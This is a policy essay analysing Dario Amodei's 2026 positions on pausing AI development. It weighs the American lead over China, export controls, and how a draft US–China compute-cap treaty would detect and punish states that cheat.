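Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, treats the September essay as a reversal of the January one but calls the measures Anthropic took on its own modest. Amodei did change his position on slowing down, but he changed it less on China. In the January essay he already wanted to use chip controls to gain time, and in the September essay he asks for more time and for talks alongside the controls. The incident was roughly the kind of evidence Amodei had asked for in 2025. It helped to persuade him, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed his essay, but Beijing was not persuaded.

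The second part of the essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law with five elements, including a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Anthropic CEO: Unless the Whole World Pauses AI Research, We Won't Stop Either* (Yang, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. An American law of this kind would not bind a developer in China.

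Amodei gave three reasons in that essay for still calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be safe. Only the first concerns China. Judged by the other two alone, even a perfectly verified worldwide pause would seem to be a mistake.

Six days later, in a post quoted at length in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei repeated that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but wrote that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes, we should do it". He thought the chances were very low, especially of keeping a pause in place for long, "but we should try". The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), carrying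 a Reuters report, adds that he thought a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two.

He may have decided that the extra time would be worth delaying AI's benefits, which would reconcile the post with the essay. Either way, he no longer rejects every pause. His remaining doubts are about whether China would agree to one and whether the agreement would last.

### How long is the American lead?

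Amodei's plan depends on how long a lead the United States has over China. In May 2026 Anthropic put American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones and warned that such estimates are uncertain. Scher and colleagues similarly expect that a Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if American development paused. Such comparisons can also miss models that companies have built but not released. Still, several months is much less than the two years in Amodei's 2025 example.

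The gap in chips is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites another study's estimate that America would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

Anthropic blames the small gap between American and Chinese models on smuggling, remote access and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. It accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers. Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed these routes. But following is also cheaper than leading, because a developer who knows that something can be done avoids many failed experiments. To the extent that this explains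 the small gap, better enforcement will widen it less than Anthropic hopes.

The controls have probably made some difference. Executives at Chinese AI companies say a shortage of chips holds them back, and one called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Executives who want to buy more chips may have reason to stress the shortage, but the production figures support their account. Amodei calls the controls a "major contributor" to the American lead. It is hard to tell how much they contributed, because American companies were already ahead when Washington introduced its first sweeping controls in October 2022, and nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without them.

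The plan depends heavily on the export controls. America's lead after a slowdown would be its present lead, minus the time it gives up, plus any delay the controls cause China.

| Present lead | America slows by | China slows by | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | −6 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | 24 | 18 | 0 |

*Illustrative figures, in months. The first row is Amodei's example from 2025; the others assume a present lead of six months.*

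If America leads by six months, the extra year or two that Amodei wants would put China ahead unless China were also delayed by at least six to eighteen months. In his December post he suggested three possible sources of delay. The only one America controls is the combination of chip controls, action against distillation and better security at American companies. China would also slow itself a little, because AI threatens the Communist Party's political control, and the two countries might negotiate some restraint, such as hotlines for incidents and a ban on the most horrific military uses.

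The table may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that an American slowdown would not affect Chinese companies' progress. If they rely on copying American models, as Anthropic says, an American slowdown would slow them too. If half their progress came from copying, a year's slowdown would shrink the lead by very roughly six months instead of twelve. Anthropic's complaint about distillation is therefore also a reason to think slowing down would be less dangerous than the company fears.

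### Beijing's reply

Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay a Cold War script. Some Western journalists had already reacted similarly. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described the June coalition as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". A Chinese academic article on the June essay, published by Fudan University, examines the commercial interests and political considerations behind Anthropic's proposals.

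The insult reflects a serious objection, which is that Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while America uses export controls to try to keep it permanently short of chips, the main ingredient of AI. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that talks about slowing down are another way of keeping China behind, and that the sensible response is to build a domestic chip industry as fast as possible. Each step toward that industry would also weaken the controls.

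Amodei gave a partial answer in a footnote to the DeepSeek essay, where he wrote that the aim was to prevent military dominance by authoritarian countries, and that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits of AI. But in the same essay he looked forward to the United States and its allies perhaps taking a "commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage", which is unlikely to reassure their rivals. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected at the time that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one were not the only choices.

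Anthropic answers that talks go best when America has a large lead, because the lead gives it more influence. This is plausible if America is willing to offer something in return. The obvious thing to offer is chips, but Amodei wants to keep restricting their export. Export controls may slow China down, but if Washington will never relax them, they give Beijing no reason to sign an agreement.

The record so far doesn't settle the matter. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that, as he understood it, American officials had tried to discuss AI safety with China and found little interest. The export controls were in force then, but he didn't suggest they were the cause. They were also in force in September 2026, when the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. Chip controls evidently don't prevent all cooperation, though each side gives up far less by setting up a hotline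 than it would by limiting training.

### A lead in what?

Another complaint is that nobody defines the lead these measures are meant to protect. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* comes close to making this complaint when it describes American policymakers as fearing that China would reach human-level AI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages".

Amodei has spoken of a two-year lead and described a three-year gap as overwhelming, while his company, Anthropic, calls 12 to 24 months "enormously advantageous". Anthropic distinguishes between having the best models, using them at home and selling them abroad, and it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. A government could not work out from these statements how much of a lead is enough, or when to stop adding to it and start using it up, and Anthropic says that the competition has no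 finish line.

Months are also an awkward unit for measuring China's lag. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, six months of progress in 2027 will improve models far more than six months did in 2024. China could then be fewer months behind even as the gap between what its models and American ones can do grows.

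## Could cheating be seen and stopped? The case for an agreement

Amodei doubts that China would keep to a global pause but thinks one is worth trying for. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think that even trying would be a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, they write that China favours AI arms control partly because it "intends to cheat". They argue that the courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies broke it. Because China is behind, they add, it would gain from any rule that slowed its rivals while it secretly sped up.

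Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that inspectors could catch a cheat. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and someone counting equipment would see no difference. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the passage containing this argument. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (Lawfare, 2025), McBride and Thierer accept that nuclear inspections can work, because the ingredients of a bomb are scarce, expensive and hard to move. But they argue that inspecting AI would require deep access to models, data and code, which states would almost certainly refuse.

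These sceptics disagree about China. Dodge and Hochberg expect it to sign in bad faith, whereas McBride and Thierer think illiberal states are unlikely to sign at all, and point out that China refused to endorse a nonbinding document on military AI. A government that planned to sign and cheat would have lost little by endorsing that document. The evidence that China would cheat is indirect and comes from its record on trade agreements and from German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. The other powers knew about the German violations and did nothing, as Dodge and Hochberg say themselves, so better inspectors would not have helped.

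Their point about the courts is a good objection to any treaty that each government enforces only at home. But Scher and colleagues designed their draft agreement for two governments that don't trust each other.

### How the draft agreement would work

A developer that wants permission for a training run between 10²² FLOP and the draft's limit of 10²⁴ must first hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the FLOP it will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and they may approve only methods on an agreed list. Further training of existing models has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, because anyone can already download many of the models trained with more than 10²⁴.

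Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s and bring it into a declared site. Police and intelligence agencies would start from manufacturers' sales records and compare them with satellite images, electricity use and interviews with technicians. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues would register clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They allow two years for the smallest clusters, which seems to conflict with the 120-day deadline.

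Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The inspectors must then tell whether a declared chip is training a new model or running an old one. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so slow cables between them would let them run models but not train large ones. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues think chips that can report on their own use, and are secure enough to withstand attack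 by a state, are two to five years away.

The draft bans research into better ways of training general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and designing or making better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work. But Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might well escape notice.

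AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a simpler way to check research. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with access to staff messages, code and computer logs, most of which the companies already keep. McBride and Thierer would say that no state would agree to this. The article replies that AI companies leak so badly that a rival state can steal their secrets anyway. That may be true today, but Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want American companies to guard their secrets much better, and a government that had achieved this would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors in. Inspectors could also take what they learned home to a secret project, which would make cheating more rewarding.

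### What would happen to a cheat

A state accused of cheating would have to respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An executive council could order a surprise inspection, call for sanctions or make the state give up chips. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of a state that was trying to build superintelligence, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from members and would face the same threat of attack. A member could leave with a year's notice but would have to surrender or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. They admit that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

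The procedure for surprise inspections has a serious flaw. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and it could order an inspection only by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, or perhaps an automatic right for each power to inspect the other a few times a year.

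A veto would itself look suspicious, and the accuser could still act on its own intelligence. But bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country on suspicion is a desperate step, and the country's leaders may not believe that anyone would take it. Aschenbrenner's fear of a breakout is hardest to answer here. The declared data centres add to the danger, because a state that expelled the inspectors would already have the chips it needed. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips, which could make a breakout take a decade or more, but decided that the benefits of keeping the chips were worth the shorter warning.

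### Hidden chips, new chips and scattered chips

Large clusters are the most useful for cheating and the easiest to find.

| Hidden cluster (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Difficult |
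| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Very difficult |

*The times to 10²⁴ FLOP and the judgements of difficulty come from Scher and colleagues, slightly simplified. The times to 10²⁶ are a hundred times as long.*

A thousand hidden chips could exceed the cap in under two weeks, but the resulting model would have used only a quarter of the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. Exceeding the cap a hundredfold within a few months would take about 10,000 chips, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding a site that large. The cap is therefore low enough that small violations would do little harm, as long as algorithms don't improve.

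Inspectors would also have several chances to catch a large site. If five detection methods each had a 50% chance of success and worked independently, at least one would succeed 97% of the time, slightly above the 95% that seemed necessary in the earlier illustration of Aschenbrenner's decisive prize. But the methods would not be fully independent, because a state could defeat the sales records, satellites and electricity meters together by putting smuggled chips in a military bunker with its own power supply. The draft also allows lighter inspection of sensitive military and intelligence sites, which is probably necessary to get any state to sign, but a state that wanted to cheat would know to build there.

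Making chips secretly at home would be harder than hiding old ones, because an advanced chip factory is enormous and depends on machines that very few companies can supply. But China already has such factories and could divert some of their output. If the factories made the equivalent of 500,000 H100s a year, managers could hide the equivalent of 10,000 by writing off 2% of them as defective when they were good. Under the draft, a broken chip therefore counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. The inspectors would need to be in the factories from the start, because they could not easily reconstruct past output from the cheat's own records.

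A cheat might instead spread the chips across many small sites. Sixty-three rooms with sixteen H100s each would hold about a thousand chips, and each room would use about 11 kilowatts, far too little to detect by satellite. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work on the same job, however far apart they are, so this would clearly be illegal. It would also be slow, because the chips must exchange so much data during training. The ban on research into scattered training is meant to keep it slow, but it can't withdraw methods that researchers have already published. To match a hall of 10,000 chips, a cheat would need 625 such rooms and people to look after them, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

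### Better algorithms

All these calculations hold algorithms fixed. If better methods make training *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap is equivalent to one with *gᵗ* times as much compute at the start. Scher and colleagues use 3 for *g*, from a 2024 paper, and Amodei guessed about 4 in January 2025. After three years, a fixed cap would permit the equivalent of 27 times as much compute at the lower rate and 64 times at the higher. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model that would originally have taken between 2.7 × 10²⁵ and 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly seven to sixteen times as much as DeepSeek-R1 took. Both estimates predate the acceleration that Amodei described in September 2026, so the current rate could be higher. At 10-fold a year, the multiple after three years would be 1,000.

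Small hidden clusters also become more dangerous. At the 3-fold rate, the thousand chips that needed three years to do 10²⁶ FLOP of training could do the equivalent in about six weeks. Keeping the original level of protection would require lowering the limit on unmonitored chips from sixteen H100s to less than one. Inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

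Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to the same 2024 paper. Inspectors would get little warning of another such invention.

The draft's main response is the ban on research. The draft also calls for testing new models trained within the limits and lowering the thresholds if those models prove too capable. In urgent cases, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. If either government had secretly found a better method, it could withhold its approval.

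The figures of 27 and 64 are for a cap without a research ban. A ban would probably make progress much slower, because most researchers obey the law and they would have less computing power for experiments. Nobody knows how much slower, since no government has tried to stop an entire field that so many people already know how to work in. Even if progress were only 1.5-fold a year, the multiple would be more than 3 after three years and nearly 58 after ten. The drafters think a halt might have to last for decades.

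One of the draft's assumptions is also out of date. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could do little to advance AI research, so inspectors could focus on training and worry less about how people used the finished models. By Amodei's account, AI now does much of that research, so a state could keep every training run below the cap and use its declared chips to run models that search for better algorithms. Inspectors would have to check what the models were working on, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors examine the jobs using the most computing power and limit how long AI agents may work on their own. This could work inside a declared company, but it would not reveal a copy of the model running elsewhere.

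### If chips are hard to smuggle, are they hard to hide?

Amodei argued that traders could not smuggle $10 billion worth of chips past export controls. If he is right, a government should also find it hard to hide that many chips from treaty inspectors, and supporters of export controls should have more faith in an agreement. The same reasoning counts against Dodge and Hochberg, who cite smuggling cases as proof that nobody could enforce AI arms control but then recommend strict export controls on the same chips, including those "already in the wild".

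The inference works well for new chips from TSMC and other foreign factories. A customs officer and a treaty inspector would start from the same sales records and look for the same missing shipments. The inspector would have more power, because China would have agreed to let inspectors in, but it has no duty to help enforce American export controls. Renting chips abroad would also be less of a problem. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Under the draft agreement, those chips would be in monitored data centres no matter who rented them.

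It works less well for chips already in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, those chips would be worth between $3 billion and $31 billion, so smuggling may already have passed the level that Amodei thought impractical. Export controls only need to slow the arrival of more chips, but treaty inspectors would have to find chips that arrived years ago.

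The comparison with export controls fails for chips made in China. They never cross a border, so the difficulty of smuggling chips isn't evidence that these would be hard to hide. Huawei's output is small beside Nvidia's, but it would matter much more once everyone else had stopped expanding. The comparison also fails for the use of declared chips. Export controls succeed if a chip never reaches China, but a treaty inspector who knows exactly where a chip is must still find out what it is being used for.

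Export controls can also work with more leakage than a treaty can. They still leave China short of chips if a tenth of the restricted ones get through, whereas if a tenth of the world's chips escaped a strict treaty, whoever held them could be far ahead of everyone who had complied. Dodge and Hochberg can therefore consistently support leaky export controls and oppose a leaky treaty. But they can't consistently hold that chips are impossible to count, since their own policy depends on counting them.

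### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have not yet attempted anything like this. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not part of the talks. The system would cover incidents that threatened national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Roytburg (2026) wrote in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries also held their first AI dialogue that month, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

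After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up the incident channel. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had hoped the two countries would use the meeting to start giving AI safety more time to catch up, but an incident channel does not slow AI development.

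Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise covers how armies use AI and does not limit training or chips.

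Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to a cap. The two powers would first make joint declarations, open channels for emergencies and study methods of verification. Later they would tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The incident channel and the promise about military decisions resemble the early steps. Notice of large training runs would be a more revealing test, because each government could compare what the other declared with what its own satellites and spies had found.
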